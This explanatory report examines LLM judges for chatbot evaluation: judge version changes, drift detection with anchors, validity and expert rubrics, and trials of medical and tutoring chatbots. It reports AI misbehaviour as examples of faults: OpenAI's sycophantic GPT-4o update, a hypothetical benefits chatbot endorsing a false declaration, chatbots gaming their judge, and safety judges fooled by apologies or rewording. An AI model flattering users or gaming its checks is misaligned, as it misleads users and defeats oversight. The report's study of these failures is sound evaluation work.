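The change to the new Qwen judge comes closest to a shift in scale. When Zhang and Yang fitted a conversion of the old judge's scores on at least 40 representative proposals, it corrected most of the difference in averages. Conversion did little for individual proposals, and even a straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how much their scores changed.

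Gemma's average score shifted only slightly, possibly by chance, but the new version ranked the proposals differently. It scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. The new version was probably also the better judge, since its scores followed human reviewers' ratings of soundness most closely of the six models, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A new judge that disagrees with the old one is therefore not necessarily worse.

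The new version of Mistral gave the same score 93% of the time. It still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each proposal, so a developer who read its explanations would have seen nothing wrong. When asked only to list defects, it distinguished sound anchors from flawed ones. Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The same model's scores didn't collapse on 48 code-review tasks, so a developer has to test a new judge on the intended task with the intended prompt.

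The 59% figure overstates the effect of replacing Mistral, because 38% of the old version's top 30% changed when it scored the proposals a second time. In a comparison of single runs, replacing the judge changed 14 percentage points more of the selection than rerunning the same judge. The difference was 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

Zhang and Yang also checked whether the gap between versions arose because the new judges knew more about the proposals' subjects. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal changed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts changed it by at least as much.

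### Newer judges are not reliably better

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared relevance grades from 23 Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models with human labels. Each model graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the prompts stayed the same across versions.

A prompt that works well with one judge model may not work well with its successor. On one of the two test collections, when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the share of grades that matched the human grade fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a prompt that split the decision into smaller questions, the same replacement raised that share from 39.0% to 45.1%.

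Across both collections, GPT-4o Mini was right and GPT-5 Mini wrong on 28% of the passages. The paper describes this as 28% of the older model's correct grades, but the figure fits the paper's accuracy results only as a share of all grades. Even upgrades that improved accuracy lost some correct grades. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but on 5.7% of the passages it was wrong where version 3.1 had been right. Small updates lost fewer correct grades, with a loss of 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8.

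Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a similar lack of steady progress. Of their 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 or neighbouring releases of MiniMax, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. Neither study covered fluency, but both are reasons to check a new judge against human labels before using it.

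### The changeover

The best time to compare two judges is while both are available. The developer needs a sample of recent dialogues and an anchor set, a frozen set of replies with human labels. For a fluency judge, the anchors should include clear replies, ordinary ones and ones with faults of known severity. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough when both judges worked properly, provided the anchors were deliberately chosen to include good and bad examples. When eight anchors were drawn at random, 62% of draws lacked either good or bad examples.

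Recent dialogues are necessary because the shift measured on anchors can be too small or too large. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on 220 other proposals. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors (0.30) than elsewhere (0.11).

The old and new judges should both score everything at least twice, because a developer who doesn't know how often the old judge disagrees with itself can't tell how much of a disagreement comes from the replacement. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested judges at temperature 0 by having them compare the same pairs of answers repeatedly. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one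 disappeared from Google's platform during the study.

Zhang and Yang propose checking the spread first, then the order, then the level of the scores:

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Over half the scores on one value, or good and bad anchors less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Reject the new judge |
| Order | The two judges' rank correlation is lower than each judge's correlation with its own second run | Rescore old replies, or keep the old judge |
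| Level | The judges disagree on over 10% of pass/fail decisions | Calibrate |

They fixed these limits after seeing most of their data, so the numbers are provisional. The limits then gave sensible diagnoses for two pairs of hosted judges, including the GPT pair. Calibrating on the anchors reduced the GPT pair's pass/fail disagreements on the other proposals from 33% to 19%.

The limit on spread needs care when applied to fluency scores, because a good judge will give more than half of the replies a 5 if nearly all of them are fluent. The developer should therefore apply the limit to a set with enough faulty replies and compare the new judge's result with the old judge's.

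In a regression test, rescoring is usually better than calibration. The new judge scores the saved replies of the old chatbot version as well as those of the new one, so the same judge scores both versions. Rescoring can also rebuild a longer record. For example, twelve earlier versions with five replies to each of 300 dialogues make 18,000 replies. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a study of judges that change during use, puts the cost of one short call to Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.00156, so rescoring them all for fluency would cost about $28. Calibration is mainly useful when a developer has kept the old scores but not the replies.

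Saved replies also help a developer who has already lost the old judge, because the new judge can score them and the developer can compare the results with the old scores on file. The old judge's noise remains unknown unless the file includes repeated scores of the same replies. The developer should also save the prompts, preferably in their own code. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform and its feature for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026.

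If the new judge fails the check on spread, the developer can reword the prompt and repeat the test, or try another model. The old judge should stay in use until a replacement passes.

### Using anchors to watch for silent changes

After the changeover, the new judge can keep rescoring the anchor replies. These replies and their human labels don't change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge, its prompt or the software around it.

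Li tested this with human-rated answers from AI assistants. The judge scored five qualities, including coherence and verbosity but not fluency. Partway through, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every twentieth answer, the system detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth answer, it detected the change in all 60, typically about 500 answers after the switch. On a separate dataset of human-rated summaries of Reddit posts, the system detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger anchor set.

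A common way to check whether the judge has changed is to repeat an ordinary 5% significance test after each new anchor score. Each repetition is another chance of a false alarm, and in Li's simulations this approach raised one in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a bet, at fair odds, that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the probability that the stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. Li ran ten such bets, one for each direction of change in each quality, and raised the alarm when any stake had grown a hundredfold, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%.

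An anchor set can miss a change in the judge that affects only one kind of text. If the judge starts giving lower scores only to French replies, and 5 of 200 anchors are in French, the average anchor score will barely change. If the chatbot gets worse at the same time as the judge changes, the anchors show the change in the judge but not how much of the drop in scores is due to the chatbot.

The human labels can also go out of date. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes on chatbots with fixed versions to argue that people's standards have risen. A reply that people labelled fluent in 2023 might seem wordy now. A new judge that marks it down would then appear to have drifted, even though it agrees with current readers. Having people periodically relabel a sample of the anchors would reveal the change in standards.

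### Open-weight or hosted judges

A developer can keep a copy of an open-weight judge, so no provider can withdraw it. During the work for *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of long programming sessions, one company retired its hosted copy of DeepSeek-V3 before the researchers had finished, but they found the same weights at another host. For a Qwen model that they ran themselves, they recorded the software version, the numerical precision and the number of chips. Such records matter because different software or hardware can change some verdicts even when the weights are identical.

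Hosted models don't always make better judges, although the usual argument for them is that the strongest models are hosted. With the single prompt in Yu and colleagues' study, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B matched human grades more often than any hosted model on one collection (58.1%), though Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better on the other. The study used cheaper hosted models, and several of them correlated better with the human grades than Qwen. On Zhang and Yang's anchors, the gap between sound and flawed proposals was 3.9 standard deviations for Gemma 4 and 3.2 for Qwen 3.6, compared with 3.1 for GPT-5.5.

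None of this shows which kind of judge is better at fluency. The most relevant evidence is the earlier study of programming assistants, in which the open-weight Gemma 4 31B agreed with people about which was more natural in every clearly different pair. A developer can find out which judge is better for a particular chatbot by testing both on the same planted faults. If the open-weight judge detects nearly as many as the other, being able to keep using the same version is a good reason to choose it.

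A frozen judge becomes less useful as chatbots improve and their remaining faults become subtler. A judge from 2026 may eventually miss most of those faults. The developer will then have to replace it too, but can choose the date and run the old and new judges side by side for as long as necessary.

Even if the hosted judge is clearly better, a developer can also have a frozen open-weight judge score the same replies for comparison. Suppose the hosted judge's average falls by 0.3 points between two chatbot releases while the frozen judge's stays level. The developer should have the hosted judge rescore the previous release's replies before looking for a fault in the chatbot.

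## Why good scores do not show that a chatbot is fit for its purpose

Good scores for fluency, sense and specificity do not show that a chatbot is fit for its purpose. A developer may conclude that they do when a new version passes every step of the release rule, with replies as good as before on all three criteria and human labels that confirm the judge's scores.

A chatbot is fit for its purpose if it does for its real users what its developer built it to do, without unacceptable harm. The scores measure the quality of its sentences, not what happens to those users. Good scores would show fitness only if good sentences were enough to bring about the right result, but a well-written answer can still fail a user because it gives one wrong date.

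### One wrong deadline

An imaginary city has a chatbot that advises people on housing benefit. A user writes that the city refused her claim in a letter dated 3 March, and asks how long she has to challenge the decision. Under the city's rules, she has one month from the date on the letter.

| Version | Reply | Fluency | Sensible? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | "You have one month from the date on the letter, so ask for a review by 3 April." | 5 | Yes | Yes |
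| New | "You have two months from the date on the letter, so ask for a review by 3 May." | 5 | Yes | Yes |

A user who trusts the new version and sends her request on 20 April is too late, and may lose months of benefit.

The judge followed its prompts correctly here. The fluency prompt given earlier allows a 5 for a false reply, and the sensibleness prompt rules out checking facts about the outside world. Meena's human raters did have to reject factually wrong replies, but a rater who didn't know the city's rules would have passed both of these. The two versions would still tie even with perfect labels and a million test dialogues.

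The specificity score even rewards the wrong behaviour. The reply "There is a time limit, so check your letter" would fail on specificity because it would suit almost anyone with a refused claim, but it would have sent the user to the right date, if the letter gives one.

This example refutes the claim that good scores are sufficient. A defender could retreat to a weaker claim, that good scores at least make fitness more likely. How much more likely depends on how often unfit chatbots get good scores too. Suppose the new version has an even chance of being fit, and that 95% of fit versions and 90% of unfit ones would pass all three tests. Then

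P(fit, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%

The pass raised the probability by about one point. A fail would have lowered it to 33%, so the developer would have learned much more from it. The percentages are invented, but it is realistic for nearly everything to pass a fluency test, as in the Korean chatbot study.

When models differ greatly in strength, it is fair to guess that the one that writes better also gets more facts right, because strong models tend to be good at everything. That guess is much less reliable for two versions of one chatbot, because developers often improve one ability at the expense of another, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2.

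### Whether a chatbot needs all three qualities

If the qualities are not sufficient, they might still be necessary. Whether they are depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Fluency | Sensibleness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on benefits | Clear enough to act on | Essential | Useful only if the details are right |
| Practising a foreign language | Essential, because learners copy what they read | Usually needed | Less important |
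| Playing a confused patient for medical students | Broken sentences may be realistic | Contradictions may be realistic | Needed to keep the patient's story distinct |
| Telling people what to do in an emergency | Short and plain | Essential | "Call an ambulance now" suits many emergencies |

For the benefit claimant, getting the right deadline matters more than getting a polished, grammatical reply. The simulated patient should sometimes give replies that are not fluent or sensible, and a judge given no information about the exercise would report its most realistic replies as faults.

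For almost any purpose, a chatbot's replies must meet some minimum of readability, because people can't act on a reply they don't understand. Above that minimum, more fluency may add nothing. A drop in fluency score from 4.9 to 4.7 might matter a great deal for a writing assistant but not at all for the benefits chatbot.

Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *Foundation Metrics*, that scoring a healthcare chatbot has to take account of who the user is, which area of health the chatbot covers and what task it performs. In their proposed set of measures, sensibleness, specificity and interestingness are averaged into a single item, and the other measures include robustness, trustworthiness and empathy. A doctor may need drug names and doses that could put a patient at risk, but a judge scoring specificity would pass the detailed reply in both cases.

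### Validation and validity

Engineers distinguish between checking that a product meets its specification and checking that it suits its use, which is called validation. *AI RMF 1.0*, a guide to managing the risks of AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". NIST took this definition from the international quality standard ISO 9000:2015. A new edition, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), has since replaced that standard and changed some definitions, so the current wording may differ.

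NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a proposed standard for testing AI distinguishes validation from verification, which checks a product against its developer's specifications. If the city's contract requires an average fluency score of at least 4.5, judge scores can help verify that the chatbot meets that requirement. To validate the chatbot, the city has to establish that it meets the needs of people claiming benefits, which requires knowing who those people are and what they use the chatbot for.

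The company that built a chatbot's underlying model usually can't show on its own that the chatbot is fit for its purpose. NIST notes that model developers understand their models in depth but are unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use them. End users know the context but lack technical insight. A model provider's fluency scores may therefore be accurate but give little evidence of how well the chatbot would work in a city's benefits service.

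Validity is a related idea from measurement theory, the study of how researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. It concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of an interpretation or use of a score, not of the test itself. A fluency score can therefore be valid evidence of how well a chatbot writes but not of how good its advice is.

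Kane's method is to write out the argument from score to conclusion and then look for evidence for each step. For the benefits chatbot, the argument might run as follows:

1. The judge's scores match what competent readers would say about the replies.
2. The test dialogues resemble the questions that claimants ask.
3. Claimants understand the replies and believe them.
4. What they learn is correct and applies to them.
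5. They act on it and get the result they are entitled to.
6. The chatbot does this without unacceptable harm to anyone.

Agreement studies and bias tests provide evidence about the first step, and a well-chosen suite provides evidence about the second. None of these provides evidence for the fourth, fifth or sixth, and a fluency score supports the third only to the extent that clear prose helps people understand. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that a more general conclusion requires stronger conditions and more evidence. Concluding that the chatbot is ready requires all six steps, whereas concluding that fluency has not dropped on these 400 dialogues requires only the first.

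AI researchers often skip such steps. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of claims that a model has achieved general reasoning, based on its score on graduate-level exam questions.

### Seven questions about a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the problem to how people design AI evaluations. They distinguish four levels. Evaluators need to turn a broad background idea, such as "good benefits advice", into an explicit definition of what someone could observe if the advice were good. They then use that definition to design a measuring instrument, such as a judge with a prompt, which produces measurements.

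Developers often go straight from a broad idea, such as a "good" chatbot, to a tool for measuring it. A team may copy a fluency prompt from another project without deciding what good advice is. Writing the definition first lets people without technical training object to it. In Wallach and colleagues' main example, a team wants to measure text that demeans social groups and lists the language patterns to count. People with disabilities might point out that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", a gap that would be hard for them to notice in finished software.

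Wallach and colleagues also describe seven kinds of evidence about validity. Applied to the claim that good judge scores show the chatbot gives good benefits advice, they lead to these questions:

| Kind of validity | Question about the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the three qualities look like a reasonable measure of good advice? |
| Content | Do they cover everything important about it, such as correct deadlines? |
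| Convergent | Do the scores agree with an established measure, such as assessments by trained advisers? |
| Discriminant | Do they differ from measures of something else, such as politeness? |
| Predictive | Do users who get high-scoring replies send more requests on time? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what is already known, for instance that bad advice leads to complaints? |
| Consequential | What happens if the city relies on the scores, for example by closing its telephone line? |

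The claim lacks content validity because none of the three criteria covers deadlines. Wallach and colleagues argue that checking a judge against human labels, which some developers consider enough, tests only one narrow kind of validity. They add that evidence from one context may not hold in another, and that the evidence should be stronger when the stakes are high.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to LLM judges. It examines four common assumptions: that the judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, make evaluation scalable, and are cheap. Early studies had mostly supported the first assumption by showing that judges' scores correlate with human ratings, which is evidence of convergent validity. But this evidence is only as good as the human ratings, which researchers have collected inconsistently.

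Chehbouni and colleagues use fluency as an example. Annotators for SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, assessed whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three papers that tested judges on SummEval, one kept that definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The annotators had used a scale from 1 to 5 and compared five summaries at a time, while the judges' scales included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. A high correlation in such a study doesn't make clear what the judge and the annotators agreed about.

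Chehbouni and colleagues also question whether judges respond to substance. In one study they cite, adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety judge classify it as harmless. In another, small changes in wording made judges misclassify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. Both studies tested older safety judges, and Chehbouni and colleagues say their literature review is not exhaustive. Their paper is good evidence that researchers had checked judges too narrowly, but it doesn't show how often current judges fail.

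### A judge can be consistent without noticing what changed

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured one part of this problem by combining two checks described earlier. The first uses harmless edits, which shouldn't change a judge's verdict, and the second uses edits that should change it. A judge that answers "yes" to everything would pass the first check perfectly and fail the second.

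Seven language-model judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed which verdict was correct, as human annotators confirmed. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time after style edits, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when the correct verdict had changed.

All seven judges were better at noticing edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it more certain, by an average of 12 percentage points. For example, if the original claim is that a method may improve flood forecasts in one river basin, the first kind of edit extends it to all basins. The second kind keeps the one basin but says that the method "substantially and consistently" improves forecasts.

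In benefits advice, the second kind of change turns "you may qualify" into "you will certainly qualify". Both are fluent, sensible and specific, but the second could persuade someone to sign a lease they can't afford. The study covered scientific claims, and nobody has shown that judges are equally insensitive to such changes in advice. But it does show that developers can't assume a judge is sensitive to these changes just because its scores are consistent.

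Chen and colleagues also tested how much of the agreement between judges and people could come from style alone. A simple predictor that used only surface features of the text reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67% of the human votes from MT-Bench, the test that established GPT-4 as a judge. Guessing between two answers would match about 50%. Part of a judge's agreement with such labels may therefore reflect shared preferences about style.

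### What the three scores leave out

The judge cannot check whether the chatbot gave the right deadline. A developer could tell the judge to check facts anyway, but it would then rely on what its model learned in training, which may not include a small city's rules, or may include last year's. If the chatbot and the judge learned from the same outdated web page, the judge would approve the mistake.

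Chatbots that can act for their users raise a similar problem. If a chatbot replies "I've sent your request to the benefits office", only the office's records show whether the request arrived. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) treats whether a model's statements match its actions as a separate question for evaluation.

The judge's only information about the user's situation is also what she wrote. Suppose she spent most of March in hospital, and the city accepts late requests from people who were ill. "Ask by 3 April" is the correct general answer, but on 10 April it could lead her to give up a claim she could still save. A good adviser would ask why she hadn't replied sooner. Reiter (2023), a specialist in text generation, makes the same point about testing medical AI on exam questions, which leave out the difficulty of getting accurate information about symptoms from patients.

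Other effects appear only after the conversation. The user may misread the date, fail to find the form, or be so alarmed by a list of penalties that she never applies. Reiter reports that health advice from ChatGPT could be accurate but still inappropriate, and warns that such text can needlessly frighten or depress people. His evidence was preliminary and came from a 2023 model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. A judge that reads only the transcript cannot detect such effects, though trials that measure users' outcomes can.

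An average score also does not show who is harmed or how badly. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each give wrong answers to 20 of 1,000 users, an error rate of 2%. The old version's mistakes are about office hours, and each costs someone a $5 bus trip, or $100 in total. The new version's mistakes are about deadlines, and each costs someone $1,200 in lost benefit, or $24,000 in total. As with the rare test cases discussed earlier, an overall rate can also hide that most of the mistakes affect one group, such as people who care for a disabled relative. NIST's guide makes the general point that measurement should take into account that some failures cause greater harm. Mistakes can also harm people who don't use the chatbot, such as a claimant's children if the rent goes unpaid.

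Finally, the chatbot may behave badly in a way that the rubric doesn't mention. Suppose a user says he sees no reason to declare his partner's income, and the chatbot answers, "That makes sense, since you pay the rent from your own account." The reply is well written, follows from what he said and is specific to his case, but it encourages him to make a false declaration. A judge can penalise this only if its instructions include checking whether the chatbot agrees too readily.

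### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a ChatGPT update with a similar fault. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company tested the update and why it released it anyway. Sycophancy here means pleasing the user at the expense of good judgement. Besides flattering people, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

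The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

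OpenAI then tested the combined model in several ways:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, especially on behaviour |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model felt in practice | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
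| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide | No obstacle to release reported |

None of the evaluations that OpenAI ran before release specifically tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

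OpenAI chose to launch the model because its measurements were good, despite a few people's unease. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

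OpenAI's account doesn't mention LLM judges or describe any of these tests as judging fluency, so the case isn't an example of a fluency judge missing a fault. It is still relevant because OpenAI also inferred from good results that its model was fit to release, and its evidence was much broader. Good results on usefulness and personality, plus the approval of real users, did not establish that the model was fit to release, so good scores for fluency, sensibleness and specificity could not have done so either.

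The A/B test also shows that evidence from real users does not always validate a model. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people may like being agreed with. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test checked for it.

This is the company's own early account, and it includes no scores. OpenAI also does not report how often expert testers have had doubts about models that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to say how much weight a vague feeling deserved. OpenAI responded by making behaviour a possible reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

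### What expert-written rubrics add

A defender of LLM judges can fairly object that these arguments show only that fluency, sensibleness and specificity are too narrow as criteria. A developer can also give the judge the relevant facts and have experts write down what a good reply must contain.

OpenAI's HealthBench, the medical test, works this way. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion points, positive for things a reply should do and negative for things it shouldn't. A model judge decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

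A benefits adviser could write a similar rubric for the user with the refused claim:

| Criterion | Points | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the deadline as one month from the date on the letter | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Gives a deadline later than the real one | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Mentions that the city accepts late requests from people who were ill | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 15 | | 10 (67%) | −10 (−67%) |

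The two versions no longer tie. The judge doesn't need to know the city's rules, because it only has to compare the reply with a date in its instructions. The rubric also exposed a weakness in the old version that none of the three original scores could show. Large penalties for dangerous mistakes let the adviser account for how serious each mistake is. Once somebody has identified a fault such as sycophancy, a developer can write a criterion for it and check every later release against it.

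With this improvement, the deadline example no longer works as an argument against judges in general. With enough good rubrics, a developer can support a much stronger claim, such as that the chatbot gives correct deadlines in 200 situations that advisers consider typical. Despite their criticisms, Chehbouni and colleagues also think that judges could make evaluation more realistic and interactive if used properly.

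Each of the omissions becomes smaller, but none disappears:

| Left out by the three scores | What an expert rubric can add | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Correct answers for the test questions | Questions outside the test, and rules that change after the expert writes the rubric |
| The user's situation | Credit for asking about likely exceptions | What real users don't mention or describe wrongly |
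| Conduct | Penalties for every known fault | Faults that nobody has thought of |
| Later effects | Credit for features that experts think will help | Whether users understand, act and benefit |
| Who is harmed | Larger penalties for serious errors, and test cases from vulnerable groups | How often each group meets the error, and harm to people outside the conversation |

Outdated facts in the rubric are a particular problem because they can reverse a result. If the city extends its deadline to two months and nobody updates the rubric, the judge will penalise the chatbot version that gives the correct deadline. The test suite therefore needs an owner who keeps track of changes to the city's rules as well as to the chatbot.

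The judge can also apply a good rubric badly. Qwen3-32B's verdicts on HealthBench criteria often depended on whether it considered them separately or together. Chen and colleagues' results suggest testing each important criterion with a pair of replies that differ only on that point, such as "may qualify" and "will certainly qualify".

A detailed rubric doesn't remove the danger of training a chatbot merely to score well with its judge. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft discusses this danger under the name of Goodhart's law. A chatbot that learned to mention illness in every reply about deadlines would earn the five points each time, but users who were never ill would have to read more to find the date.

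A longer rubric can't add evidence that the transcript doesn't contain. Other methods, such as expert review and trials with users, can collect that evidence, though no finite test can rule out every failure. NIST's recent drafts reflect this difference. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, says that automated tests are useful when time, expertise or money is short but cannot meet every evaluation objective. In August, NIST followed with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for assessing real-world impact and outcomes. The agency asked for comments even on the definition of validation, so the terms are not yet settled.

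The city could gather the missing evidence about the benefits chatbot by asking some users a week later what deadline they remembered, and by comparing the dates on their review requests with the dates on their letters.

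## What tests of chatbots on their purpose have found

Following up the benefits chatbot's users would not show what they would have done without it. People who ask a chatbot about deadlines may be better organised than those who don't, and might have sent their requests on time anyway. To find out whether the chatbot helps, the city needs a comparison group, among other things:

| Element of the test | For the benefits chatbot |
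|---|---|
| A stated purpose | More people with refused claims ask for a review in time |
| Real users | People whose claims the city has just refused, not staff playing them |
| A comparison condition | Similar people who get only the usual letter and telephone line |
| An outcome outside the transcript | The dates on the review requests |
| A count of harms | Missed deadlines, false declarations and abandoned claims |
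| Enough time | The month that claimants have, and longer if the city wants to know who won |

The city should decide at random whose letter mentions the chatbot, then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored the offer. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who ask in time without and with the offer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, the city needs about 1,250 people per group. But if only a third of those offered the chatbot use it, and only they gain the 5 points, the average gain shrinks to 1.7 points and the city needs about 11,700.

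Detecting rare harms also requires large groups. If none of 300 users suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. A 2025 version was titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the possible causes of the symptoms.

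The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

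| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using the models | About as often as people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. So access to a chatbot didn't help people, even though the models could produce the right answers.

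Information got lost in both directions between users and models. When people described the symptoms, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many users left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

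The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and a judge scoring fluency could give both replies a 5.

Simulated patients were a poor substitute for people. They did better on average, and their results barely predicted which scenarios would give people trouble. In scenarios where simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often, real people did so only 2 to 3 points more often. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions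 predicted people's results no better. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

The participants were playing a role, so they did not feel the pain or fear of a real emergency, and the scenarios covered common conditions. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will also do better. We would not use these percentages to describe a current chatbot. The study is much stronger evidence that developers should test with people, because the two tests without human participants missed most of the problem.

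### Tutoring

The results of several large trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, conflict on whether the tutors help. Researchers express the effects in standard deviations (SD) of students' scores. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Setting | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-led lessons with Gemini, Sierra Leone | Usual lessons | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
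| Remedial sessions with Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Tennessee | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| Course-integrated tutor at a US university | Sections of the same course without it | −0.37 SD in final grades |
| AI tools designed by instructors at 19 universities | Classes without them | +0.32 SD, mostly in supervised exams |

The outcomes differ too much to rank the tutors by these figures, but the figures show that access to an AI tutor can help, do little or cause harm.

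*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, which Google and the education organisation Fab AI ran with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Teachers in half the classrooms used Gemini in two lessons a week for eight weeks. They set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, had students work in pairs and then discussed the material with the whole class. An outside company wrote and scored the tests. The benefit may have been tiny or very large, since its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Stronger students gained more.

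Sixty-nine percent of students in the Gemini classrooms reached the planned 12 hours of use, far more than the researchers had expected. The gain reflects the combined effect of the teacher, lesson plan, partner and chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of it came from Gemini's replies.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. They randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy's practice software with its chatbot tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% of the students tried Khanmigo, the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without a chatbot, so Khanmigo may have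 added nothing.

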